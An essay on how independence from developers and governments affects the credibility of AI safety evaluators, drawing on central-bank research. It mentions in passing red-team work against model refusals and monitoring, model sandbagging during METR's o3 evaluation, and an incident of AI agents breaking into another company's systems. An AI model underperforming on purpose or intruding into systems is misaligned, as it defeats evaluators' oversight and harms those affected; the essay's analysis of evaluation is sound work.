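# How institutional independence affects the credibility of AI safety evaluators

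## AI safety evaluators and how pressure reaches their findings

AI safety evaluators test AI models, or review a developer's safety claims about its models, and report what they find. Companies draw on this work when deciding whether to release a model, and lawmakers have begun to require it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires the companies that sign it to have independent evaluators test their models (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). Illinois passed a law in 2026 requiring the largest developers to undergo a yearly outside audit from 2028, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026).

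Almost nobody who relies on an AI safety finding can check it. Repeating a test takes rare expertise, computing power and access to the model, which its developer controls. A hospital or a minister told that a model is safe therefore has to trust whoever ran the test, so it matters a good deal whether anyone could have pressured the testers.

### What evaluators do and who they are

Capability tests measure what a model can do when someone tries hard to get the most out of it. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, gives the example of testing whether a model would help a novice in biology make a dangerous pathogen. The evaluator might collect questions from specialists, experiment with prompts and try to get round the model's refusals. In a safeguard test, the evaluator attacks the defences around the model, such as the monitoring that should catch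 misuse.

In other evaluations, the company writes a report arguing that its model poses little risk, and an outside evaluator checks the evidence and reasoning. The nonprofit METR did this for a report by the AI company Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance and count METR's review among the first audits to reach the lowest. At higher levels, the auditor relies less on the company's word, and at the highest, the auditor can rule out serious deception.

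AI companies do most of the testing themselves. Their teams know the models best and have the fullest access, but they work for the firm that wants to sell the product. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a supporting role for outside evaluators, who confirm a company's claims, add methodological independence or supply expertise that the company lacks.

Some evaluators are government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which produced the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), has ten members, including Kenya, Japan and the European Union. Government institutes can work with classified material and don't depend on AI companies for funding. Brundage and colleagues credit the British and American institutes with finding safety problems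 that developers then fixed before release. But they doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough specialists to do the bulk of the work, and they prefer that private bodies do the audits and public authorities set the rules.

Private evaluators are separate from both the state and the developer. METR and Apollo Research are well-known specialists, and large commercial auditors are starting to enter the field. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic has joined with the consulting firm Accenture to build an evaluation practice. Some lawmakers want to license private evaluators as independent verification organisations (IVOs), which a public authority designates to check AI systems. California created such a designation in September 2026 but did not require developers to use an IVO.

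*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), traces every evaluation in 75 public system cards, the documents that companies publish to describe a new model and its testing, to the body that ran it and that body's funders. Of the 519 evaluations mapped, 68% were internal. The same few outside evaluators work with many of the developers, and some take money from developers whose models they help evaluate. Their funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and it is significantly more concentrated than it would be if allocated at random.

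Companies write system cards, so the mapping covers only what companies, evaluators and funders chose to disclose. Brundage and colleagues found that some cards mention outside evaluators only in general terms and others omit them, so the true share of outside evaluations may be higher. Counting evaluations also gives a quick benchmark run the same weight as a month of attacks by experts. Comparing the concentration of funding with chance is a weak test, because no funder awards grants at random. Knowing which evaluators could survive the loss of their largest funder would be more useful, but a count of evaluations does not show this.

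The figure also doesn't mean that companies test everything thoroughly. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Goswami and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers issued with their models, along with 248 outside sources. It found that the developers' own reporting on matters such as bias, privacy and environmental impact was sparse and often superficial.

### Independence, credibility and accountability

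Suppose that Orrin, a fictional AI company, is ten days from releasing a model. Wexcombe, a fictional public evaluator, has tested whether the model can break into a hospital's computer network, and it succeeded in seven of twenty trials. The ministry that funds Wexcombe has just signed a large contract with Orrin.

Wexcombe is independent if it can choose that test, reach that conclusion and publish it without needing another party's permission or fearing its punishment. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) adds two practical conditions: an evaluator must have the means to run and repeat its tests, and it must be able to keep operating. Wexcombe would not be fully independent if it ran its trials on computers that Orrin lent and could take back, even if its staff could speak freely.

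Legal independence is the protection written into statutes, charters and contracts. Wexcombe's statute might let its director publish without asking the minister, and its contract might let Orrin comment on a draft but not block it. Actual independence is the protection that holds in practice. If the director telephones the ministry before each report and drops any finding it seems uncomfortable with, Wexcombe has little actual independence despite its strong legal protection. *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (Debelle and Fischer, 1994) similarly cautions that most measures of central bank independence rest on legal provisions, which do not necessarily turn into effective action.

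Credibility is how far a finding should change the belief of someone who cannot check it. For example, a hospital manager is deciding whether to let Orrin's model near her network. If 30 of 100 similar models can break in, her estimate of the danger should start at 30%. Wexcombe's test misses six of those 30 and never raises a false alarm. If Wexcombe tests all 100 without pressure, it issues 76 clean reports, six of them wrong, so a clean report should lower her estimate to about 8%. If pressure turns half of the 24 alarms into clean reports, 18 of the 88 clean reports are wrong, and her estimate should fall only to about 20%. If pressure turns every alarm into a clean report, her estimate should stay at 30%.

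She couldn't tell from the wording of a clean report which of these situations she was in. But when everyone is pressing Wexcombe to reassure, an alarm that gets out remains fully credible. Pressure in the other direction, from a government hostile to Orrin or a funder committed to finding danger, would undermine the credibility of alarms but not of reassurance.

Accountability, as Bovens defines it in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, is the duty to explain one's work to a body that can question it and impose consequences. Everyday use is much broader and covers almost any good conduct. If Wexcombe put all its test logs on a website, that would be transparency, which Bovens does not count as accountability on its own, because no particular body has to read the logs or respond to them. Wexcombe would be accountable to a parliamentary committee that could summon its director, find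 the work careless and press for a resignation. Accountability in Bovens's sense also concerns only what Wexcombe has already done, so a minister who must approve the report beforehand is exercising control instead.

Capture occurs when an evaluator serves those it judges, or one interest among them, instead of the public. It can happen without bribes or orders. For example, Wexcombe's staff may hope for jobs at Orrin, or come to think that a good test is one Orrin's engineers find reasonable. Kalkar and colleagues warn of ideological capture as well as capture by industry.

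An independent evaluator need not decide everything for itself. Debelle and Fischer separated goal independence, the freedom to set the final aims of monetary policy, from instrument independence, the freedom to choose the means. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand had only instrument independence, because a contract with the government fixed its goals and the bank chose how to reach them. A central bank under orders to deliver a given growth rate of the money supply would have neither. Some two decades later, in the speech *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect*, Debelle still argued that politics should set the goal and that the bank should pursue it as it sees fit and answer for the result.

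For Wexcombe, this would mean that parliament decides whether attacks on hospitals matter enough to test for, and Wexcombe decides how to test for them. Kalkar and colleagues similarly argue that IVOs should not determine for themselves which risks call for regulation. On how to test, Brundage and colleagues ask that auditors define their own measures instead of validating ones the company has picked.

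This distinction is harder to maintain for evaluators than for central banks. An instruction to test only attacks from outside the hospital's network sounds like a goal, but it could determine the result if Orrin's model is dangerous mainly once it is inside the network. The case for leaving goals to others also assumes that a political process sets them, but when a private evaluator works under contract to a developer, the developer may be setting them.

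### Where pressure can bend a finding

Governments and companies can influence an evaluator's findings by putting pressure on what it examines, what access it gets, what it concludes and what it publishes. Kalkar and colleagues argue that developers already largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays, what gets published and how people interpret it, because they own the models and the data.

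Governments and companies can influence an evaluator's findings without altering any result, by limiting what it examines. The ministry could remove hospitals from Wexcombe's remit, and Orrin could offer its model for chemistry tests only. Governments do sometimes redefine the field. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* notes that the British institute changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name in February 2025, and the international network has since dropped "Safety" too. These changes show who can redefine the subject, though they don't prove that anyone altered a test. Brundage and colleagues found at the end of 2025 that outside assessments of companies dealt mostly with models and rarely with risk management or safety culture. This may be because the field is young, but one would also expect it if companies gave access to the areas they minded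 least having examined.

A company can put pressure on evaluators by limiting their access. It can let them only send the model questions and read its answers, give them just a few days, and withhold details of how it trained the model. In its preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model, METR noted that it had limited access to information about the model and that its set-up was not robust to sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by the model under test. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, cites the passage in arguing for wider access. Better access terms have not removed the problem. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research worked inside OpenAI's offices to investigate how its AI agents had broken into another company's systems. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant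 infrastructure data.

A government can pressure evaluators by withholding security clearances or classified data. Thurnherr and colleagues note that some tests for biological, chemical or nuclear risks require them. Another evaluator can also control the access that testing requires. In a joint exercise of the international network in 2025, Kenyan researchers built tasks on fraud and translated test data into Kiswahili, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing. Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran any model. They also studied twelve African evaluation projects. Those in which local researchers designed the tests but did not control the computers, funds and model access achieved partial independence at best.

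Some of these limits protect legitimate secrets, such as a developer's unreleased work or a state's weapons data. The limits damage credibility when readers do not learn what the evaluator could not see.

Pressure on an evaluator's conclusions is harder to observe. An official could mention to Wexcombe's director that next year's budget is still open. An Orrin manager could wonder aloud who will test the next model. Often nobody has to say anything, because an evaluator that depends on repeat business or continued access can work out which conclusions might put them at risk. Thurnherr and colleagues describe this incentive for private evaluators, and Adan and colleagues cite earlier work on the same effect among researchers who rely on industry's computers. Both describe a motive, but neither documents an evaluator changing a result because of it, and a softened judgement would rarely leave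 a written record.

Pressure can reach the findings last at publication. The ministry could classify Wexcombe's report or delay it until Orrin's model is on sale. Orrin could use a contractual right to redact material before the report appears. Brundage and colleagues say that developers usually grant deeper access under individually negotiated contracts, that the public rarely sees the terms, and that developers can substantially influence the timing and publication of the results. Readers of the published version cannot tell whether someone toned down or withheld a bad result.

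Pressure on evaluators is harder to detect the earlier it comes. Staff can leak a suppressed report, and a committee can demand it, but neither is possible if the evaluator never ran the tests. A guarantee of free publication therefore offers less protection than it seems to when someone else chooses the evaluator's questions and provides its access to the system.

### Central banks, statistics offices and scientific advisers

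AI evaluators have existed for only a few years, but other institutions have dealt for much longer with powerful people who want a particular answer. Central banks, statistics offices and scientific advisers are useful comparisons because they do expert work that most citizens cannot check, for governments with a stake in the result. Their experience is mainly relevant to pressure from the state. Financial auditing is a closer parallel for pressure from a paying client.

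When a central bank raises interest rates, the decision takes effect, whereas Wexcombe can only publish and hope that somebody acts. Debelle remarked that "a track record requires a track," and central banks have one in the inflation target, against which the public can judge them almost in real time. An evaluator that wrongly clears a dangerous model may look exactly like one that rightly clears a harmless model until someone misuses the dangerous one, which could take years or never happen.

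Statistics offices do the work most similar to that of AI safety evaluators, because they measure things and governments dislike some of the results. But they measure much the same things every year by settled methods, and nobody owns what they measure, such as the unemployment rate. Orrin, by contrast, owns its model, can refuse to show it, and can replace it next month with a version that Wexcombe has never seen.

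Scientific advisers weigh evidence, much of it from other people's research, for a government that then makes the decision. They face a temptation to shade their judgement towards what the minister can use. An AI safety evaluator usually has to produce the evidence as well, and its finding is about one company's product. An adviser on floods or vaccines can often use studies from many laboratories, but Wexcombe may be the only outsider that Orrin has given access to its product.

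## How much independence adds to credibility: the central-bank record

The hospital manager in the earlier example knew how often pressure had turned Wexcombe's alarms into clean reports. Real readers rarely know this and have to guess whether the evaluator is captured at all. A second example, again with invented numbers, shows how much depends on that guess.

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 AI models are unsafe. An honest evaluator catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 safe models. It issues 830 clean reports, 20 of them wrong, so after a clean report, a reader who is sure the evaluator is honest should lower their estimate of the risk from 10% to 2.4%. A captured evaluator calls every model safe, so its reports give a reader who is sure it is captured no reason to change the 10% estimate.

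A reader who thinks an evaluator is equally likely to be honest or captured can imagine each kind testing 500 of the models. The honest evaluator issues 415 clean reports, of which 10 are wrong, and the captured one issues 500, of which 50 are wrong. In total, 60 of the 915 clean reports are wrong, so the risk after a clean report is 6.6%. Doubt about the evaluator's honesty therefore removes more than half of the reassurance that a clean report would give if the evaluator were known to be honest.

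As in the earlier example, this kind of suspicion does not weaken a warning. The honest evaluator is right in 80 of its 170 warnings, so a warning means a 47% risk as long as there is some chance that the evaluator is honest.

| Chance that the evaluator is captured | Risk after a clean report | Risk after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.4% | 47% |
| 10% | 3.3% | 47% |
| 50% | 6.6% | 47% |
| 90% | 9.4% | 47% |
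| 100% | 10% | no warnings occur |

If there is instead a 50% chance that the evaluator flags everything, perhaps because its funder wants evidence of danger, a warning means a risk of only 15%, while a clean report still means a risk of 2.4%. Readers need to know which result an evaluator's sponsors want before they discount its findings.

An evaluator's history also affects its credibility. Suppose a reader thinks an evaluator is as likely to be captured as honest, and then sees it issue ten clean reports on ten different models. An honest evaluator would produce such a run only about one time in six, so the reader should now put the chance of capture at 87%. In this example, a single warning would remove the suspicion, so even an honest evaluator has a reason to want to issue one early, which could distort its judgement. But a real captured evaluator may publish minor embarrassing findings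 and hide a major one, in which case its warnings prove little about its next clean report.

How likely capture is and whether legal protection makes it less likely are empirical questions, and economists have studied both for decades in the case of central banks.

### Why governments gave up control of interest rates

A central bank can stimulate the economy by cutting interest rates, and a government facing an election may want it to do so regardless of what happens to prices later. The usual case for keeping politicians out of this decision rests on three works, which the Bundesbank's April 2026 speech *Central bank independence* discusses in order.

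Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the underlying problem in 1977. Suppose a government promises stable prices, and unions and employers sign wage agreements for the year on that basis. Once they have signed, unexpected inflation makes labour cheaper and firms hire more people, so the government does better by breaking its promise. The unions expect this and ask for higher wages at the start. Economists call this time inconsistency, because the plan that was best at the outset stops being best once people have relied on it.

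Robert Barro and David Gordon applied the idea to inflation in 1983. In a simple version of their model, the government tries to minimise π²/2 − 4(π − πᵉ), where π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation that the public expects. The first term is the harm from inflation, which grows faster the higher inflation already is. The second is the benefit of the extra employment that surprise inflation creates, set arbitrarily at 4 units per percentage point. The government raises inflation to 4%, where the harm from a further increase would equal the benefit. But the public can work this out and expects 4%, so there is no surprise and employment doesn't rise. If the government could have committed itself to zero inflation, employment would have been the same and prices would have been stable.

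Kenneth Rogoff's 1985 remedy was to give the decision to someone who dislikes inflation more than the government does. If this person counts the harm from inflation twice as heavily, she stops at 2% inflation. But she will also do less to support employment when a shock hurts the economy.

A government can take back the powers it has given to a central bank. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) begins with a children's story in which Frog tries to stop himself and Toad from eating cookies. Frog puts the cookies in a box, ties it with string and uses a ladder to put it on a high shelf, but Toad points out that they can climb the ladder.

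A central bank needs people to believe a promise about its own future conduct, whereas an AI evaluator needs them to believe a report about something that is already true or false. Disbelief in the bank's promise does harm by itself, because people who expect inflation demand higher wages, which help cause it. By contrast, the hospital manager's doubts about the report on Orrin's model don't make the model more dangerous.

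Time inconsistency does apply to the evaluator's sponsors, however. Before the test, Orrin and the ministry can both sincerely promise to let Wexcombe publish whatever it finds, because a clean report would be worth little without that promise. Once the model has broken into the hospital's network, both would gain by withdrawing the promise. A protection is therefore most valuable if the sponsors accept it before anyone knows the result and cannot easily withdraw it afterwards.

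Rogoff's remedy, a governor known to hate inflation more than most people do, can help a central bank but does not transfer to an evaluator. If Wexcombe's director were known to be more alarmed about AI than the evidence warrants, readers would discount her warnings. An evaluator needs independence without that bias, and studies of central banks often measure the two together. The index that Cukierman and colleagues built gives a bank extra points if its law puts price stability first. Posen (1995), in *Declarations Are Not Enough*, quotes the economist Charles Goodhart on why this matters. Goodhart pointed out that Russia's central bank was independent of the executive but had no mandate for price stability, and that counting it as independent would have wrecked the link between independence and low inflation.

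### What the law predicts and what it misses

To build their index, Cukierman and colleagues read the central-bank laws of up to 72 countries, 21 of them industrial, for four periods between 1950 and 1989. They scored sixteen features of each law from 0 to 1. For example, a governor with a term of more than eight years scores 1 for that feature, while one whom the executive can dismiss unconditionally scores 0 for dismissal. They then combined the scores, using weights that they thought plausible:

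| What the law covers | Weight |
|---|---|
| Governor's appointment, term, dismissal and other offices | 20% |
| Who makes monetary policy and who wins a dispute | 15% |
| How much priority price stability has | 15% |
| Limits on lending to the government | 50% |

In the 1980s West Germany had the highest score, 0.69, and Poland the lowest, 0.10.

In industrial countries, greater legal independence of the central bank was associated with lower inflation. The estimated effect is moderate. Moving from Norway's score of 0.17 to West Germany's higher score corresponds to inflation about three percentage points lower. Almost all of the effect came from limits on lending to the government, which forbid what a government short of money is likely to request. Neither the rules on appointing and dismissing governors nor the rules on who makes policy contributed significantly.

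In developing countries, a central bank's legal independence did not predict inflation. The laws there were no weaker on paper, since the median independence score was almost the same as in developed countries. Argentina, Peru and Nicaragua all had above-average legal independence and some of the highest inflation in the sample.

Argentina shows how this could happen. The law gave the governor a four-year term, but by tradition the governor offered to resign whenever the government, or even just the finance minister, changed. Governors lasted about a year on average. Cukierman and colleagues therefore counted how often each country changed its governor, reasoning that a government that frequently chooses new governors can keep choosing obedient ones. They thought independence would start to suffer seriously once governors lasted less than four or five years, because governors would then change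 more often than governments.

In developing countries, this count of governor changes predicted inflation well. If a country that changes its governor every five years has inflation of 11%, the estimate implies inflation of about 48% in an otherwise similar country that changes its governor every year. The legal term of office explained very little of how long governors actually served.

Turnover is also an imperfect measure of independence, because a compliant governor may keep the job for decades. Iceland changed its governor once in 29 years but had the highest inflation of the industrial countries. High inflation may also cause turnover, by leading governments to dismiss governors. Cukierman and colleagues found that turnover and inflation each predicted the other a decade later. They describe a vicious circle in which inflation discredits the bank and a discredited bank allows more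 inflation. The link from turnover to inflation remained when they tried to remove the reverse effect statistically.

They also sent a questionnaire to monetary specialists, mostly in central banks, asking how things worked in practice, such as who won disputes, who set the bank's budget, and how tight the lending limits were. In the 22 countries with enough answers, the replies predicted inflation even after allowing for the law and the turnover of governors. The sample is small and the answers are subjective, but people close to the institution evidently knew things that could not be learned from the law or the turnover of governors.

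The best-known result in the field comes from Alesina and Summers (1993), *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, which compared only rich countries, sixteen members of the OECD, and found lower and steadier inflation where central banks were more independent. It found little sign that independence affected growth or unemployment, which suggested that countries could have low inflation with almost no harm to either. Posen disputes this, citing studies by himself and others in which reducing inflation raised unemployment more, if anything, where central banks were more independent.

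In July 1997 the British Treasury told Parliament that a survey had identified twenty studies, all but two of which linked central-bank independence to lower inflation (Hansard 1997). This agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because many of the studies of that period drew on the same small group of rich countries and on similar readings of the same laws. Christopher Crowe and Ellen Meade repeated the simple comparison with more countries and newer data and found a "puzzlingly weak or non-existent relationship" (*Central bank independence and transparency*, VoxEU). The Bundesbank speech cites a later study of more than 100 countries, which found that independence had a significant effect in only a minority of them.

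Legal independence doesn't seem to stop politicians from pressuring central banks. Binder (2021), in *Political Pressure on Central Banks*, used regular country reports to record which of 118 central banks were under political pressure between 2010 and 2018. In an average year about 10% were, including some with strong legal independence, and the pressure was nearly always for lower interest rates. Her Econbrowser blog post of the same title adds that pressure was unrelated to indexes of legal independence overall, although stronger laws went with slightly less of it in poorer countries. *De Facto and De Jure Central Bank Independence* (2024) reports that, among 32 banks, pressure was about twice as common under populist leaders.

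Binder could count only the political pressure that somebody reported. Her data miss governors who cut rates before the president has to ask, but readily capture those who resist in public. Her figures are therefore a better measure of how often politicians push openly than of how often they get their way. She did find that pressure was associated with higher inflation.

Researchers including Garriga (2016) and Romelli, in *The political economy of reforms in Central Bank design*, have since assembled larger collections of central-bank laws. Romelli finds that reforms over the past five decades have generally increased central banks' independence from the executive. *Central banks face threats to their independence*, an article in The Conversation by researchers who study these laws, reports that some governments have more recently begun to weaken them. It also argues that legal protection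 has helped to reduce inflation even in authoritarian countries, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that law matters only where governments respect it anyway.

Governments can also weaken a central bank's independence without changing the law, by making political appointments. The Bundesbank speech describes work by Vasso Ioannidou and co-authors, who find that legal independence has risen in many countries since 1980 while the appointment of governors has become more political. The political appointments weakened the link between legal independence and low inflation. An index based only on statutes would show independence rising in such a country.

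### What happened when independence changed

Sudden changes in central-bank independence within one country give a better test of its effect than comparisons between countries, which can't separate independence from everything else that differs between, say, Germany and Argentina.

On 6 May 1997 the new British chancellor, Gordon Brown, announced that the Bank of England would set interest rates itself. The gap in yield between ordinary British government bonds and those whose payments rise with prices indicates how much inflation investors expect. Spiegel (1998), in *Central bank independence and inflation expectations*, found that expected inflation for the longest bonds fell by 0.34 percentage points in a day and 0.60 over two weeks. Chadha, Macmillan and Nolan, in *Independence Day for the "Old Lady"*, confirmed that the decision surprised the markets and found that medium- and long-term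 interest rates fell by about half a percentage point.

The Bank had not yet made any decisions under the new rules, so its conduct can't explain the fall. Spiegel concludes that institutional change can move expectations by itself. But investors also learned that the new government cared enough about inflation to give up a useful power, and Chadha and colleagues read the announcement as a signal of this kind. Investors might have been less impressed if a court or a foreign lender had forced the same law on an unwilling government.

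*Threats to Central Bank Independence* (Bianchi, Kind and Kung, 2019) examines the opposite case, in which independence is threatened. It uses Donald Trump's tweets urging the US central bank, the Federal Reserve or Fed, to lower interest rates. Traders can buy contracts whose value depends on the Fed's future rate, so the prices reflect the rate they expect. If traders had thought the Fed immune to pressure, the tweets should not have changed those prices.

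The messages had a small effect. Within five minutes of the average message, the expected interest rate fell by 0.26 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). If the only possible outcomes were no change and a quarter-point cut, this would mean that traders thought a cut 1 percentage point more likely. Contracts that expired before the Fed's next meeting did not react, as expected, because the Fed could not act on the message before then. Over a full day, the expected rate fell by 2.15 basis points, about eight times as much.

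The reactions to all the messages total 10 to 27 basis points when measured over five minutes and 64 to 115 when measured over a day, depending on how far ahead traders were looking. The Fed had raised rates by 225 basis points between 2015 and 2018, so the larger total would be substantial. It is also less reliable, because other events during the day can move markets. Bianchi and colleagues also found signs that actual policy became looser after the messages, although the Fed may have been responding to market expectations and not to the president.

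Drechsel (2026), in *Political Pressure on the Fed*, measured pressure over a much longer period, using the daily schedules of American presidents from 1933 to 2016. He found more than 800 meetings, calls and other contacts with Fed officials, including 160 under Richard Nixon and six under Bill Clinton. A president may contact the Fed just for advice in a recession, so Drechsel built his estimate around one episode in which he thinks the motive was plainly political. In late 1971 Nixon wanted looser monetary policy before the next year's election, and he was in touch with the Fed's chairman, Arthur Burns, 17 times in one quarter.

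There is plenty of evidence that Nixon put pressure on Burns, because Nixon taped his conversations and Burns kept a diary. Burns recorded a "stern letter" from the president urging him to expand the money supply. It is less certain that Burns gave in, and Drechsel concedes that the diary contains no conclusive proof. The votes of the Fed's policy committee suggest that he may have. Between Burns's appointment and the election, 20 of the 22 dissenting votes were for tighter policy than the committee adopted. Between the election and Nixon's resignation, 12 of the 17 were for easier policy. Another historian of the period, Robert Hetzel, thinks that Burns blamed inflation on causes such as union power, which would explain his loose policy even if he wasn't trying to help Nixon.

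Drechsel uses a statistical model to find other quarters in which contacts rose, interest rates fell and prices went up together, and he requires that pressure be the main cause of the 1971 spike in contacts. He estimates that pressure half as strong as Nixon's, kept up for six months, raises prices by about 7% over the following decade, with no lasting gain in output or jobs. The model assumes that pressure raises prices at first, so it can estimate how large and lasting the rise is, and whether the economy gets anything in return, but it can't prove that pressure raises prices. He got similar results after adding Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Fed in the 1960s.

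Political pressure on the Fed raised prices more than an ordinary interest-rate cut did. Drechsel attributes this largely to how visible the pressure was. When newspapers report that the president is pressuring the Fed, people change their expectations. In terms of the Bayes example, the public raises its estimate of the chance of capture, which makes the institution's reassurances less credible whether or not it has given in.

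The reaction since 2025 has been different again. The Bundesbank speech describes research by two of the bank's economists, Ivan Frankovic and Sören Karau, on Trump's renewed attacks on the Fed, during which he also tried to remove the Fed governor Lisa Cook. When pressure rose, yields on US government bonds fell, as they would if investors expected lower interest rates. But share prices also fell, gold rose and the dollar weakened, while expected inflation did not increase. Frankovic and Karau infer that investors were worried about American institutions in general and were moving money out of the country. A central bank has an interest in this conclusion, and other events of those years could have unsettled investors, but prices moved close enough to Trump's individual posts to make pure coincidence unlikely.

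Pressure can also make an institution resist in order to look independent. Bianchi and colleagues found that interest rates fell considerably after Presidents Johnson and Reagan publicly criticized the Fed. When the criticism came from an official speaking for the first President Bush, policy did not visibly change, and the Fed's transcripts suggest that it partly wanted to be seen as independent. An evaluator under attack may likewise be tempted to keep a doubtful warning because withdrawing it would look like giving in.

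### Whether independence is the cause

Posen objects that countries don't adopt central bank independence at random. Inflation hurts some groups more than others, and countries where those groups are powerful tend to have both an independent central bank and low inflation. If so, making the central bank legally independent in a country where those groups are weak would achieve little.

He thinks the financial sector is the crucial group, because banks lose from inflation, follow the central bank closely and supply some of its senior staff. To measure how effectively banks could oppose inflation, he gave each country up to one point for each of three features: banks could combine several kinds of financial business, which gives them common interests; someone other than the central bank supervised them, which removes a source of conflict with it; and the state was federal, which gives them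 more ways to exert influence. He then subtracted the probability that two randomly chosen legislators belonged to different parties, because a national lobby can deal more easily with a few disciplined parties.

Among seventeen OECD countries between 1950 and 1989, those with higher scores on Posen's scale tended to have more independent central banks and lower inflation. A one-standard-deviation increase in the score corresponded to inflation 1.3 percentage points lower. Once Posen controlled for this score, legal independence no longer predicted inflation. The pattern was similar but weaker when he added fifteen developing countries. In the 1980s, Belgium had the highest score but one of the least legally independent central banks, and its inflation was only about 5%.

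Other cases support the same conclusion. *The fallacies of central bank independence* (Forder, 2022) notes that Margaret Thatcher's government brought British inflation under control and that François Mitterrand reversed his own inflationary policy in France, both without independent central banks. Even Paul Volcker, the Fed chairman often credited with ending high inflation in the United States, had the job because President Carter chose him.

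However, Posen's measure is indirect. He looks at whether a country is federal and how its banks are organised, and infers from this that bankers lobbied successfully. Federal states and countries with few parties differ from others in many ways. His regressions also don't quite test his theory. He argues that political support and an independent central bank are together sufficient for low inflation, and that neither is enough alone. To test that, he would need to check whether independence works better where support is strong, but he checked whether it has a separate effect when support is held constant.

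The Bundesbank speech describes several later attempts to isolate the effect of independence itself. Crowe and Meade used a statistical method meant to remove common causes and found that greater independence still lowered inflation. In a 2021 study of advanced economies, Itai Agur found that reforms came before falls in inflation and that falls in inflation did not predict reforms. In most such studies, according to the speech, the effect shrinks but does not disappear. It also varies between groups of countries in ways nobody has explained well. Of two recent papers that split their samples, one found an effect only in developing economies and the other only in advanced ones.

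The changes within countries are a better answer to Posen than more regressions. Expectations moved overnight on 6 May 1997 in Britain and within five minutes of a presidential message in the United States, too quickly for British bankers' or American society's attitudes to inflation to have changed. Posen could reply that these are short-term reactions, and that his argument concerns what happens over decades when nobody defends the institution. Both positions can be right, because a reform can change what people believe on the day and still fail later if it has no allies when it becomes hard to maintain.

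### What carries over to AI evaluators

The sizes of these effects don't carry over to AI evaluation, so the hospital manager can't use them to calculate how far to adjust her estimate of Orrin's model. But suppose evaluators were captured about 10% of the time, as often as Binder's central banks came under pressure, and readers could not tell when. In the Bayes example, a clean report would then leave a risk of 3.3% instead of 2.4%, which most readers could accept. The true figure is probably higher, because Binder missed quiet pressure and because AI companies can withhold the access evaluators depend on, while few governments can withhold a central bank's data. However, some of her central banks resisted the pressure, which points to a lower figure.

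Over 90% of the pressure on central banks that Binder recorded was for easier policy, so readers of a central bank's statements at least know which way to discount them. AI evaluators may face pressure in different directions, from developers who want reassurance, a government that wants reassurance one year and a scandal the next, and funders who worry about catastrophe. Taking money from both sides does not make an evaluator neutral, because outsiders don't know which side prevailed in a given report.

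Evidence from practice should count for more than evidence from statutes. The central-bank record suggests two bad signs for an evaluator: directors who leave soon after unwelcome findings, a kind of turnover similar to that of Argentina's governors, and staff who privately say that the funder wins every dispute. Legal protections can still help. The clauses on lending mattered in industrial countries because they blocked a specific demand that governments were bound to make. The equivalent for an evaluator would be a clause that stops its sponsor from delaying a report or ending access after a bad result. However, a sponsor blocked from applying pressure in one way may find another. For example, a ministry that can no longer edit Wexcombe's reports can still remove hospitals from Wexcombe's remit. SUERF's policy note *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline?* raises this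 possibility for central banks under the name "seesaw effect".

Central banks also benefit from a public measure of their credibility that no AI evaluator has. Bond and futures prices showed within minutes that traders doubted the Fed, and anyone could look them up. Without such a measure, an evaluator could lose its credibility among the people who know it best while hospitals and ministers went on relying on its clean reports for years.

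Posen's question about allies is the most awkward one for anyone setting up an evaluator. Banks had money at stake in stable prices, understood the subject and talked to the government constantly. The organisations that lose from false reassurance about AI, such as hospitals, insurers and firms that build on other companies' models, are scattered, while the developers are few and well organised. Many of the organisations that lose don't yet know they share an interest. Posen found that banks in countries with long-running high inflation had stopped opposing it and adapted their business to profit from it. Similarly, a hospital that can blame its software supplier for a break-in may not much care whether Wexcombe's report was honest.

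## Setting the mandate: what scientific advisers show

An evaluator's mandate affects how much anyone gains by distorting its findings. Wexcombe could only report that Orrin's model broke into a hospital network in seven of twenty trials. It could also recommend that Orrin hold the model back. Or the law could forbid Orrin to release the model until Wexcombe approves it.

### Finding, recommending or deciding

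An evaluator that only reports findings is the easiest to ignore. That also gives a minister less need to interfere with it, because she can accept the finding and still allow the model's release. The remaining pressure is mostly over what the evaluator tests and how it words the result. The British AI Security Institute has roughly this mandate, since it tests models but cannot stop a company from releasing them. People who disagree about AI policy can all use such findings, much as rival parties argue from the same unemployment figures.

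Evaluators who make a recommendation have to weigh the danger against the model's benefits and the drawbacks of delay, and experts in breaking into networks know no more about those benefits and drawbacks than other people do. A government that rejects a public recommendation has to explain itself, so it would rather settle the wording before publication. Readers who dislike the recommendation may also start to doubt the finding behind it.

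Post and Bienzeisler (2024), in *The Honest Broker versus the Epistocrat*, tested whether scientists can give policy advice without losing the trust of people who disagree with it. They showed German adults a news item in which a scientist reported research and gave advice on school closures, domestic flights or wolves. In some versions the scientist claimed that the research proved the policy right, while in others the scientist offered the policy as an option and acknowledged that the research covered only part of the problem. The more modest style narrowed the gap in trust between people who agreed with the advice and people who didn't, mainly by raising trust among those whose views the advice challenged most. This suggests that evaluators lose less trust if they keep their findings visibly separate from their advice. It doesn't show that they should keep quiet about policy, because the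 scientist gave advice in every version.

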